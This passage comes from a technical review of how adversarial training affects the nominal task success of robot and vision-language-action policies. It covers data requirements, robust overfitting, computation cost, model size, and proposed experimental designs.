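The policy still responded to the target after learning to ignore backgrounds, and success with new target poses rose by 11 points with the "ignore" term alone. The "react" term alone had little effect, perhaps because it rewards any change in the action, including a wrong one. In a version that varied the camera angle, the method's success rate fell only slightly at familiar angles, from 71.0% to 70.4%, and rose by 10 to 12 points at new ones.

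These results suggest that invariance does no harm when the training changes only what is irrelevant. But Peng and colleagues did not search for worst-case changes or test different instructions, and they relied on the simulator to identify exactly which pixels belonged to which object.

*Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) avoids teaching the policy to take the old action when the goal has changed. A human operator moves objects or changes the instruction partway through a demonstration, and the recorded actions then follow the new situation.

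### Why LIBERO can miss a loss of instruction-following

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLA models under seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks. Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting posture lowered success by about 60 points on average. Rewording the instructions lowered it by 25 points, and only new backgrounds had a smaller effect.

Two tests checked whether the models understood language well. With the instruction left blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, but its success fell sharply on Long. The second test kept the Object scenes but changed the target named in the instruction, for example asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the models usually went for the original object.

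A likely reason is that the policy can identify the task from a familiar Object scene alone. *APT* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from several benchmark studies, in which most VLA models used instructions as labels for known tasks and failed when the instruction named a new object or skill.

This makes it hard to interpret robustness to language. A policy that ignores its instruction is perfectly robust to rewording and may do just as well on the Object suite. RobustVLA's better results on reworded instructions could therefore mean that it interprets them better or that it depends on them less. As a remedy, Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings, which raised its success on reworded instructions from 81.0% to 85.8%. They don't report testing the retrained model with swapped instructions, so the same question remains open for their result.

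A swap test for nominal loss would go like this:

1. Choose scenes with at least two objects that the policy has learned to pick up, and make sure the training data pairs the same layouts with different instructions.
2. Start the standard and the hardened policy from identical scenes, once with each instruction.
3. Record whether the arm takes the named object, the other object or neither.
4. Compare how often each policy takes the named object when it takes one at all. With two objects, 50% is guessing.

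Counting "neither" separately matters because a hardened policy may grasp better but follow instructions less reliably, as SmolVLA did. The test also needs a standard policy that already follows instructions. The models in *LIBERO-Plus* fail the swapped tasks before any hardening, so hardening could barely lower their success on those tasks. The experiment with the red and blue balls worked for SmolVLA because its demonstrations made the colour word useful to the policy.

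### Unseen objects and the transfer of robust features

Direct tests of adversarially trained VLA models on unseen objects or swapped instructions are very scarce. The policies have a lot to lose here, because handling new objects is one of the main benefits of pretraining. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), ACT, a policy without such pretraining, cleared familiar dishes in 86% of trials and unseen ones in about 12%. π0 fell only from 85% to 81%. (The study also calls OpenVLA and RDT-1B stable, but they succeeded in only 12% or 13% of trials with unseen dishes.)

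*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on robot actions can erode the general reasoning of the vision-language model. A control given the same amount of extra ordinary training would therefore matter here too. The paper's 50 simulated tasks would suit this comparison because they test language, vision and objects separately.

The closest evidence on VLA models comes from *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, where hardening policies on some suites lowered their nominal success on others. The paper's best method for combining the changes from Spatial and Object reduced this loss but did not always remove it. Success still fell from 79.2% to 74.4% for OpenVLA on Goal and from 81.0% to 75.8% for π0 on Long. The policies had already learned those tasks, so the objects were not new to them.

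The weight changes from hardening on Spatial and on Object were also nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.09. Much of what an encoder learns from hardening may therefore be specific to its training scenes, although some of the protection carried over.

The same paper cites a 2026 study by Waseda, Kurita and Echizen that directly addresses generalisation and reports "view collapse" in adversarially trained policies with several cameras. If the term means that a policy comes to depend on one camera, the damage might not show up in ordinary scores. In Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% with a wrist camera and 95.3% when trained without one. After they moved the main camera, the version with the wrist camera scored 59.7% and the version without it scored 16.8%.

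Results for image classifiers are more hopeful. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and standard networks after retraining them on 12 other classification tasks and on detecting and outlining objects. The robust networks did as well or better, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. Robust training can evidently produce visual features that are useful for new categories once a network has training data for them, but a robot that meets an unseen object has no such data.

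Robustness itself may not extend to new objects either. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that earlier methods of training on adversarial camera angles made networks robust mainly for objects seen in training, and proposes a method that also helps with unseen ones.

The robot results in changed surroundings are less encouraging than the ImageNet result. Lechner and colleagues' gesture classifier and simulated car both did far worse after adversarial training when tested in a new place or season, although neither experiment involved new objects.

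## The cost in demonstrations, simulated steps and computation

A policy that loses task success under adversarial training may recover some of it with more recorded demonstrations, more simulated steps, or more computation for each network update. Papers often combine these into a single "training cost", but one can rarely replace another. For example, a laboratory with thousands of processors may still have only 50 demonstrations of a task.

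### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can take far more data than ordinary accuracy. In their model, the label *y* is +1 or −1, and each example has *d* inputs scattered around a class mean:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta,\;\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta\|_2=\sqrt d$$

They let the noise σ grow with the fourth root of *d*, which keeps the ordinary task easy in any dimension. A single labelled example is then enough for 99% accuracy. If an adversary can change every input by up to ε, the number of examples *n* needed for 99% accuracy under attack lies in the range

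$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where *c* and *c*′ are constants and ε is at most 1/4 (very small budgets need no extra data). Below the lower limit, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing under attack. The upper limit doubles whenever the number of inputs quadruples.

In an example with 224 by 224 pixel colour images, each of the 150,528 values has a class mean of +1 or −1 and noise with standard deviation σ = 12, and the adversary can change each value by up to ε = 0.25. The simplest classifier averages the training examples, after reversing the sign of those labelled −1, and compares new images with the result. Trained on one example, it correctly classifies about 99.6% of undisturbed images but almost no attacked ones. It needs about 12 examples to exceed 99% under attack. A single example gives a very noisy estimate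 of the class mean, so many of the classifier's weights are wrong. These errors mostly cancel out over an undisturbed image, but the adversary can exploit all of them at once.

The theorem is about accuracy under attack, and in this example a shortage of data doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. It therefore doesn't prove that adversarial training with few demonstrations must lower ordinary task success. The evidence for that comes from experiments such as those of Raghunathan and colleagues, where the loss of ordinary accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

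Schmidt and colleagues found a similar need for data with real images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack. They also found that one example is enough again if every input is either +1 or −1, because a network can round each altered value back to the nearer of the two. A rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, but made no difference on CIFAR-10. A robot's contact switches are binary, but its camera images and joint angles aren't.

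Robot policies are exposed to this problem because they often learn a task from tens of demonstrations. Pretraining on other images probably helps, though the theorem doesn't cover it. None of the robot studies discussed here measured how many extra demonstrations an adversarially trained policy needs to match a standard policy's success rate when there are no disturbances. RobustVLA's physical trials varied the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100, but both policies succeeded every time.

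Some of the extra data does not need demonstrated actions. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which depends only on whether the output changes under attack. A robot could record images for the stability part without anyone demonstrating the task. Xu and colleagues already train their encoder this way.

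However, more data doesn't always reduce the loss of nominal performance. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases where a larger training set makes a robust model less accurate on undisturbed data. More data wouldn't have helped the gesture network much either, because it couldn't fit the attacked images it already had.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training also makes it harder to decide when to stop training. In standard training, error on new images usually keeps falling or levels off, even once the network fits all its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, error on attacked new images can rise as training continues, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, this error reached a low of 43.2% soon after epoch 100, when the training schedule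 first reduced the size of the updates. It rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although error on attacked training images was still falling. On ImageNet, continued training raised error on attacked new images from 62.7% to 85.5%.

Early stopping was the best simple remedy. When Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point for a smaller CIFAR-10 network, its robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point in training. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another network lowered the best robust error to 40.2%. Early stopping also changed how methods compared. Ordinary PGD training reached a robust error of 42.3% at its best point, slightly better than the 43.4% reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

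Choosing when to stop training is harder for a robot. Holding back five of 50 demonstrations for validation removes a tenth of the training data, and error on the held-back frames poorly predicts closed-loop success. Running attacked episodes throughout training would be a better test but would take much longer. Lechner and colleagues trained all their driving networks for 900,000 updates of 64 images each, regardless of the perturbation budget. If the best stopping point depends on the adversary, this fixed training length puts some of those networks at a disadvantage.

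### Simulated steps for the policy and the adversary

Walking robots can generate their own data, but a learned adversary also needs experience. In ATLA, for example, the steps that train the adversary don't train the policy. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) say in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that this doubles both the simulated steps and the computation.

WocaR avoids the extra steps because it estimates the worst case from experience the policy has already collected. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, it needed half as many steps as either ATLA or RADIAL-PPO. RADIAL-PPO has no learned adversary and trains using bounds on the network's output, so extra steps can come from slower learning as well as from a second learner.

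These figures compare robust methods with each other. The clearest comparison with standard training would be a plot of undisturbed return against total steps, including the adversary's. The main learning curves of Liang and colleagues show return under four attacks instead, so we can't use them to work out how many steps each method needs to reach the same walking speed. Two methods with the same total may also give the policy different amounts of practice. If ATLA splits its steps equally between the policy and the adversary, its policy practises for only half of them, which could partly explain a lower undisturbed return.

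### What a multi-step attack adds to each update

Each update in standard training takes one forward and backward pass. A *K*-step attack adds *K* more, so adversarial training takes *K* + 1 times as many passes. The multiple is 2 for FGSM, 4 for a three-step attack and 11 for ten-step PGD.

The exact increase in computation depends on which weights the training changes. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes one unit of computation, tracing the error back to the input takes another, and calculating the changes to all the weights takes a third. An attack step needs only the first two, so ten attack steps and an update take 23 units, about 8 times the 3 units of an ordinary update. If only the last few layers are trainable, an ordinary update takes little more than one unit, but each attack step still takes two because it must trace the error back to the pixels. Adversarial training then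 takes about 21 times as much computation as ordinary training.

RobustVLA uses nine passes for each update, one for the clean term and four for each of the two disturbed terms. Its 30,000 updates therefore involve about as many passes as 270,000 ordinary updates. Hardening only the visual encoder takes much less computation, because neither the attack nor the update has to run the language model.

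Reported budgets differ in what they count, so their ratios aren't directly comparable.

| Policy | Cheaper training | More expensive training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR network | Standard, 20 epochs | Certified, 2,000 epochs | 100 times as many epochs |
| Simulated car | Standard, 900,000 updates | Adversarial, 900,000 updates | Attack passes added to each update |
| Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | WocaR | ATLA or RADIAL-PPO | Twice as many steps |
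| Ant | WocaR | Other robust methods | A third more steps |
| Atari video games | WocaR, 18 hours | SA-DQN, 35 hours | Same number of frames, nearly twice the time |

(SA-DQN applies the same kind of smoothness penalty as SA-PPO to a different learning algorithm.)

In the LiDAR comparison, from the 2022 follow-up by Lechner and colleagues, the certified networks were trained 100 times as long as the standard ones. With 2,705 scans and batches of 64, the standard networks received about 850 updates and the certified ones about 85,000. At the mildest safety level, the certified networks scored about 6 points lower on validation scans, but some of that loss could be ordinary overfitting from such long training on a small dataset. A standard network trained for the same 2,000 epochs would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report one.

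### Cheaper attacks and how they fail

FGSM keeps the cost to two passes with its single full-size step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L(f_\theta(x),y)}{\partial x}\right)$$

This works well if the loss rises steadily along that step. If the loss curves, the worst disturbance within the budget may lie elsewhere, and training never includes it.

When trained with FGSM, the network can also learn a loss surface that curves so sharply around each training image that FGSM's single step lands somewhere harmless, while a multi-step attack still succeeds. The training log then records high robustness that the network doesn't have. Rice and colleagues distinguish this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, from robust overfitting, which can also occur with FGSM. Attacking a few batches with PGD during training would reveal catastrophic overfitting with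 little extra computation.

Lechner and colleagues say PGD requires too much computation for training, and they used iterative FGSM for the car. But the two methods need the same number of passes for the same number of steps, so iterative FGSM reduces computation only if it takes fewer steps. They also describe a method that removes the extra passes by reusing the disturbance from the previous update. This disturbance is slightly out of date, but earlier research found that it still improved robustness.

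### A robot arm that improved with adversarial training

VERONICA is a counterexample to the idea that adversarial training always makes learning less efficient. Zhao, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Regularized Policy Learning Guided by Trajectory Optimization*, trained policies for a simulated Kuka arm to reach a target. An optimiser with a model of the arm calculates good movements, and the policy π learns to reproduce their joint torques. Training also applies a smoothness penalty, like that of SA-PPO, at each measured state *x*:

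$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big\|\pi(x)-\pi(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

Over 100 undisturbed reaching tasks with three active joints, the arm trained with the penalty stopped an average of 6.3 cm from the target, compared with 16.2 cm for a policy trained with random noise. The penalty clearly improved ordinary performance, although a 6 cm error would still be too large for most grasps. About 2% of the runs became unstable. A second version, whose policy update accounts for how the adversary will respond, had no unstable runs and an average error of 6.4 cm. The reaching experiments used one attack step per update, so the basic version roughly doubled the number of passes.

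The claim of better sample efficiency has weaker support than these results. Zhao and colleagues compared VERONICA with PPO, which learns by trial and error without the optimiser's help. They gave VERONICA 1,000 trajectories of 300 steps each and say PPO had the same amount. (The paper lists 3 million steps for PPO, but 1,000 trajectories of 300 steps make 300,000, which is also where the plot ends.) VERONICA had much lower costs, but the optimiser could account for all the difference. A fair test would compare training with and without the penalty at several numbers of trajectories.

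Comparing perturbation budgets comes closer to that test. Policies trained with ε = 0.005 or 0.01 did better than one trained without a penalty, but performance fell sharply above 0.025. The three-joint experiments normally used 5,000 trajectories and the seven-joint experiments used 25,000, so they provide little evidence about learning from 50 human demonstrations.

### When smoothness helps learning

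A policy with a single input shows when such a penalty should help. Suppose the right action is *kx*, the demonstrated actions *u* contain random errors with variance σ², and the policy outputs *gx*. A change of ε in the input then changes the output by *g*ε, and training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g\,x_i-u_i)^2+\alpha\,g^2\varepsilon^2$$

The penalty pulls *g* towards zero. This makes the policy respond too weakly on average, but also makes it less sensitive to errors in the demonstrations. The expected error is lowest when

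$$\alpha\varepsilon^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,k^2}$$

Smoothing therefore helps most when examples are few or noisy and the right action changes slowly. With α = 1, σ = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the best budget is 0.1 for 25 examples and 0.01 for 2,500. It is also 0.01 for 25 examples if the task needs a response ten times as steep. An adversarial budget normally comes from the threat, such as the size of a sensor's error, so it may be far larger than the budget that helps the undisturbed robot. A best budget that shrinks as examples increase would fit Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few training images and lowered it with many.

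VERONICA's optimiser doesn't make random errors, so the benefit in that case must have another source. A large network's output can change sharply between the states it was trained on, and the penalty limits these changes.

Smoothness does harm where the right action changes abruptly. Zhao and colleagues designed the method mainly for movements without contact, and they argue that Lechner and colleagues' robot had a fundamentally different task because it had to choose between separate categories. In a preliminary pick-and-place test, the arm needed different torques with and without a 5 kg object in the gripper, so they gave the policy an extra input for whether it is holding the object. If that input takes the values 0 and 1, the two situations differ by 200 times the disturbance budget of 0.005, and the penalty doesn't force their torques to be similar. There is no such gap between free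 movement and hitting a table when the policy only senses position, because the two can be a few millimetres apart. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest letting a second network adjust the size of the disturbance around contact points.

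## Whether larger models lose less

Using a larger network might also recover some of the lost task success. In their 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues tested networks of several sizes and suggested that even larger vision transformers, with better adversarial training, might close the gap between robustness and accuracy entirely. Theory gives some reason to expect this. In the robot experiments, though, part of the apparent benefit arises because large networks do worse after standard training, so they have less task success to lose.

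### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. If a policy's constant is low, a small change in its input can't change its action much. Suppose a function from a family with *p* parameters fits *n* noisy examples of *d* values each. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, up to logarithmic factors,

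$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the noise in the labels and *a* is how far the training error is below σ². About *n* parameters are enough to fit the examples, but the Lipschitz constant then grows with √*d*. Keeping it low takes about *nd* parameters.

The proof counts functions. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property mathematicians call isoperimetry. The chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L* fits *n* random labels is then at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A family with *p* parameters contains roughly e^*p* noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(*p* − *nd*/*L*²). This is tiny unless *L*² is at least about *nd*/*p*. (Follow-up work in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry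 assumption.)

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for classifiers, because multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten multiplies the constant by ten without changing any answer. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. The result was again that a classifier needs about *nd* parameters to fit its data and keep this distance large.

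For example, Lechner and colleagues trained on 90% of 2,029 gesture images, so *n* is about 1,826. Each image has 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, so *d* is 196,608. The product *nd* is about 359 million, slightly more than the 304 million parameters of ViT-Large, the largest network they tested. The factor √(*nd*/*p*) is 4.0 for ViT-Small, which has 22 million parameters, and 1.1 for ViT-Large. Taken literally, the law implies that ViT-Large is slightly too small for a smooth fit.

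That near match means little because the numbers behind it are uncertain. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension of ImageNet. With *d* = 40, a model would need only about 73,000 parameters for the gesture data, and even ViT-Small has 300 times as many. Their ImageNet calculation, which they call highly speculative, assumes a much larger effective dimension and gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. With *d* = 40, it would give about 560 million.

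The law also assumes noisy labels, since without noise a small, smooth function might fit them all. Gesture labels probably contain little noise. Demonstrated robot actions contain more, because operators handle the same scene differently, so the law may be more relevant to imitation learning. Even then, the limit does not apply if training stops before the policy fits the noise.

The gesture networks were pretrained on a large collection of other images, and it isn't clear whether those should count toward *n*. If pretraining has already produced features that separate the gestures smoothly, fine-tuning has little left to fit.

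Extra parameters can also reduce accuracy. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, studied linear models with more parameters than examples. Infinitely many parameter settings fit the training data exactly, and some make arbitrarily large errors on new data. In these models, adversarial training has the same effect as a penalty on large weights, which rules out the worst settings. A large network trained on few examples might therefore gain accuracy from adversarial training, because standard training works poorly for it.

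### What an unlimited classifier gives up

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied classifiers that can draw any decision boundary. They compared the boundary that is most accurate on undisturbed data with the one that is most robust to attacks with budget ε. Within any bounded region, the two are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth.

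In the earlier example of two normally distributed classes, one of them rare, a budget of 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Under the same formulas from Dobriban and colleagues, a budget of 0.1 moves the boundary by only 0.08 and lowers clean accuracy by about 0.04 points. Inputs next to the most accurate boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class, so a small shift adds few errors.

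The theorem of Morris and colleagues limits the distance between boundaries, not the error rate. Its constant can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which makes the limit weaker for images. With finite data, the number of examples needed also grows like ε to the power −*Cd*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *C* is between 1.5 and 3. For ten dimensions, ε = 0.1 and *C* = 2, that is about 10²⁰ examples. The theorem implies that a flexible enough classifier needn't lose much at small budgets, but no robot dataset is large enough for this guarantee to apply.

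### Adversarial weight perturbation

Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNets and three vision transformers on the gesture images, with five random seeds per setting. Some of the networks also trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as its input:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|\le\gamma\|\theta\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(y_i,f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

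The temporary change *v* can be at most a small fraction γ of the size of the weights. One update goes like this:

1. Attack the images as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those images.
3. Calculate the update at the shifted weights, then undo the shift and apply the update to the original weights.

AWP favours solutions that still work when the weights change a little. Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.1 that jumps to 1.0 after a small shift, and another has a loss of 0.2 that rises only to 0.3. AWP favours the second setting, although ordinary training would favour the first. Such flat solutions tend to do better on new data, which matters because robust networks overfit easily. *S2O* (2026), a newer method that also works on the weights, improved both the clean and the robust accuracy of two adversarially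 trained vision transformers.

### Gesture networks of six sizes

The table shows accuracy on undisturbed test images from a new place and time.

| Network (parameters) | Standard (%) | ε = 2 (%) | ε = 8 (%) | ε = 4 with AWP (%) | ε = 8 with AWP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24M) | 93.5 | 76.0 | 51.8 | 67.7 | 41.4 |
| ResNet101 (43M) | 85.9 | 76.1 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| ResNet152 (58M) | 87.2 | 75.8 | 41.7 | 67.3 | 41.7 |
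| ViT-Small (22M) | 94.1 | 83.3 | 41.1 | 85.5 | 66.6 |
| ViT-Base (86M) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 54.6 | 84.6 | 80.0 |
| ViT-Large (304M) | 85.9 | 89.6 | 47.2 | 86.3 | 88.9 |

The most impressive result came from ViT-Large trained with AWP at a budget of 8 levels. It scored 88.9% on undisturbed test images and 89.7% on validation images under an attack of up to 8 levels. Without AWP, the same network scored 47.2% and 58.0% at the same budget.

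Whether this network lost any accuracy depends on the baseline. It scored 3.0 points higher than the standard-trained ViT-Large but 5.2 points lower than the standard-trained ViT-Small. Over the five seeds, the gain is 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it could be chance, while the loss is 3.1. Deng and colleagues define the trade-off within a single architecture, which is the right comparison for isolating the adversary's effect. But someone choosing a network for a robot would compare this one with ViT-Small, because they could use the smaller network if they didn't need robustness.

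Larger vision transformers appear to lose much less accuracy when each is compared with its own standard version. At a budget of 8 with AWP, the loss falls from 27.5 points for ViT-Small to 2.3 for ViT-Base, and ViT-Large gains 3.0. Most of this change comes from real improvement in the hardened networks, whose accuracy rises by 22 points with size.

At a budget of 4 with AWP, the loss falls from 8.6 points for ViT-Small to −0.4 for ViT-Large, but nearly all of this change comes from the larger networks' lower accuracy after standard training. The three adversarially trained networks scored about the same (85.5%, 84.6% and 86.3%).

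The larger standard networks may have overfitted the 1,826 training images. Lechner and colleagues also used one learning rate for all sizes, which may not have suited the larger ones. If better tuning raised the standard ViT-Large to 94.1%, adversarial training would produce a loss of 5.2 points instead of a gain of 3.0.

For the ResNets, size alone didn't help. At a budget of 2, all three scored about 76%. At a budget of 8, ResNet101 and ResNet152 scored 41.7%, close to the 41.4% a network would get by always answering "idle". AWP didn't prevent this collapse. ViT-Small did better than all three ResNets at a budget of 2 and with AWP, despite having fewer parameters. Architecture or pretraining evidently mattered more here than size.

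### Certified LiDAR networks

Lechner and colleagues also compared the validation accuracy of the LiDAR network at four widths, after standard training and after certified safety training.

| Parameters | Standard (%) | Safety level 2 (%) | Safety level 3 (%) | Loss at level 2 (points) | Loss at level 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360,000 | 83.2 | 76.3 | 51.8 | 6.9 | 31.4 |
| 1.4 million | 84.7 | 76.8 | 52.8 | 7.9 | 31.9 |
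| 3.2 million | 83.9 | 76.1 | 53.3 | 7.8 | 30.6 |
| 5.7 million | 85.2 | 78.5 | 53.9 | 6.7 | 31.3 |

The certified networks gained about 2 points of validation accuracy when they had 16 times as many parameters. Networks with standard training also gained 2 points, so the accuracy lost to safety training hardly changed. Lechner and colleagues conclude that safety training benefits from more parameters, which is true of its accuracy but not of how much accuracy it loses relative to standard training.

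If every laser reading counts as a dimension, *nd* for the 2,705 training scans is about 1.5 million, roughly the size of the second network. The results don't suddenly improve at that size. This isn't a strict test of Bubeck and Sellke's law, because the certified networks had to satisfy conditions on whole regions of possible scans as well as fit the data smoothly.

For the simulated car, a larger convolutional network helped in familiar seasons at high budgets but not in autumn.

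### Robust image classifiers in 2026

Larger robust classifiers are clearly better than smaller ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of many robust ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images. The four compared here are adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with a budget of 4 colour levels.

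| ConvNeXt size | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28.6 | 73.4 | 50.1 |
| Small | 50.3 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Base | 88.8 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| Large | 198.1 | 78.1 | 60.5 |

Increasing the number of parameters sevenfold raised clean accuracy by 4.7 points and robust accuracy by 10.4. In another family, XCiT, a fourfold increase raised them by 1.3 and 6.5 points. But standard networks also improve with size, and the list contains no standard-trained versions of these networks, so we can't tell from it whether larger models lose less clean accuracy from adversarial training.

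*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust networks with standard ones. Its data come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. In July 2026, the leaderboard's newest entries were still from 2024.

| Dataset and budget | Top network, clean (%) | Top network, robust (%) | Average loss against the same architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.9 |
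| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 75.1 | 44.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

The last column averages over all listed networks for which Bunzel found a standard score for exactly the same architecture. Many of these scores come from the papers that introduced the architectures. The standard networks would probably score higher with newer training methods, so the true losses may be larger. Bunzel doesn't break the losses down by network size.

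### Separating size, data and computation

Large networks usually also get more data and more computation, so a comparison of finished models can't show which of these helped. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied them separately. They adversarially trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial images. They then fitted the test loss with

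$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of images. The constants *B* and *E* depend on the quality of the images. Once one of the first two terms is small, only reducing the other helps, and neither more parameters nor more images can reduce *E*.

With good artificial images, the best way to use ten times as much computation was to make the network about 3.6 times as large and the dataset about 2.7 times as large. With poor images, a larger share should go into the network. Earlier record-holders divided computation poorly between network and dataset. With the same computation, a network a third the size of the previous best scored 1 point higher under AutoAttack.

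Their largest run reached 74% robust accuracy, and they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because around a tenth of these no longer look like their original class. They fitted their formula to a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images, so it doesn't predict how much clean accuracy falls.

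Other experiments vary one factor at a time:

- **Data:** In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), more training images lowered both clean and robust error for a ViT-Base of fixed size.
- **Training time:** In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, accuracy and certified robustness levelled off with longer training on a fixed dataset. The benefit of more data also shrank unless the network grew too.
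- **Patch size:** *Defense That Attacks* (2025) lists adversarially trained vision transformers that cut the image into patches of 16 or 32 pixels. A network with 5.7 million parameters and small patches had 59.9% clean accuracy, and one with 88 million parameters and large patches had 59.3%.

The last result is a reason not to judge a model by its parameter count alone. Smaller patches preserve finer detail and require more computation per image. In the same list, going from ViT-Base to ViT-Large with small patches raised clean accuracy from 68.3% to 72.4% but lowered accuracy under the strongest PGD attack from 7.8% to 6.7%.

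*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks succeed about 13 percentage points less often for every tenfold increase in parameters. The models were trained in several different ways, and the attacks include random noise and geometric masks. The result therefore supports a link between size and general robustness, but it doesn't show how much ordinary task success a large model loses when it is adversarially trained.

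All of these networks choose from a fixed list of classes. A VLA model's encoder must also preserve where an object is and which features match the words of an instruction, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much task success a robot would lose.

### Why OpenVLA and π0 don't settle the question

Results for OpenVLA, which has about seven billion parameters, and π0, which has about 3.3 billion, conflict on whether larger models lose less. OpenVLA lost 1.5 points of nominal success when Xu and colleagues hardened its encoder, while π0 lost 0.5 points in *RobustVLA*, which suggests that the larger model loses more. But when another group applied the encoder defence to OpenVLA-OFT and π0, the larger model lost an average of 0.7 points and π0 lost 2.0. That difference is well within the random error of 500 episodes per test.

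Even a clear difference between the models wouldn't show that size was the cause, because they also differ in their cameras, how they produce actions and what data they were trained on before hardening. The defences also differed in the first comparison.

None of the VLA studies discussed here hardens one model family at several sizes. An experiment that does would go like this:

1. Build one architecture at three or four sizes, with the same cameras, pretraining data and method of producing actions. Vary the visual encoder and the language model separately, because some defences retrain only the encoder.
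2. Fine-tune every size with and without an adversary, on the same demonstrations and for the same number of updates. Choose the learning rate separately for each size and training method, so that no standard policy is needlessly weak.
3. Give every size the same perturbation budget and number of attack steps. A laboratory might be tempted to save computation by using fewer steps for its largest model, and the weaker adversary could then make that model's loss look smaller.
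4. Train each setting with several seeds and test all policies from the same starting scenes, on tasks hard enough to leave room for a loss. Include swapped instructions and unseen objects.
5. Attack each hardened policy with disturbances built against that policy. Use several strengths, since Xu and colleagues found that larger patches caused more failures in every model they tested.
6. Report each policy's loss against the standard policy of the same size and against the best standard policy of any size.

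A second set of runs should vary the number of demonstrations at a fixed model size. A third should give the smallest model as much total computation as the largest, because otherwise an advantage of the large models could come from their extra computation.

The experiment would need many episodes because it has to detect a difference between two drops in success rate. Suppose adversarial training lowers a small model's success rate from 90% to 87% and a large model's from 94% to 93%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point difference between those drops, the experiment would need about 6,400 independent episodes for each of the four policies, before accounting for variation between training runs.
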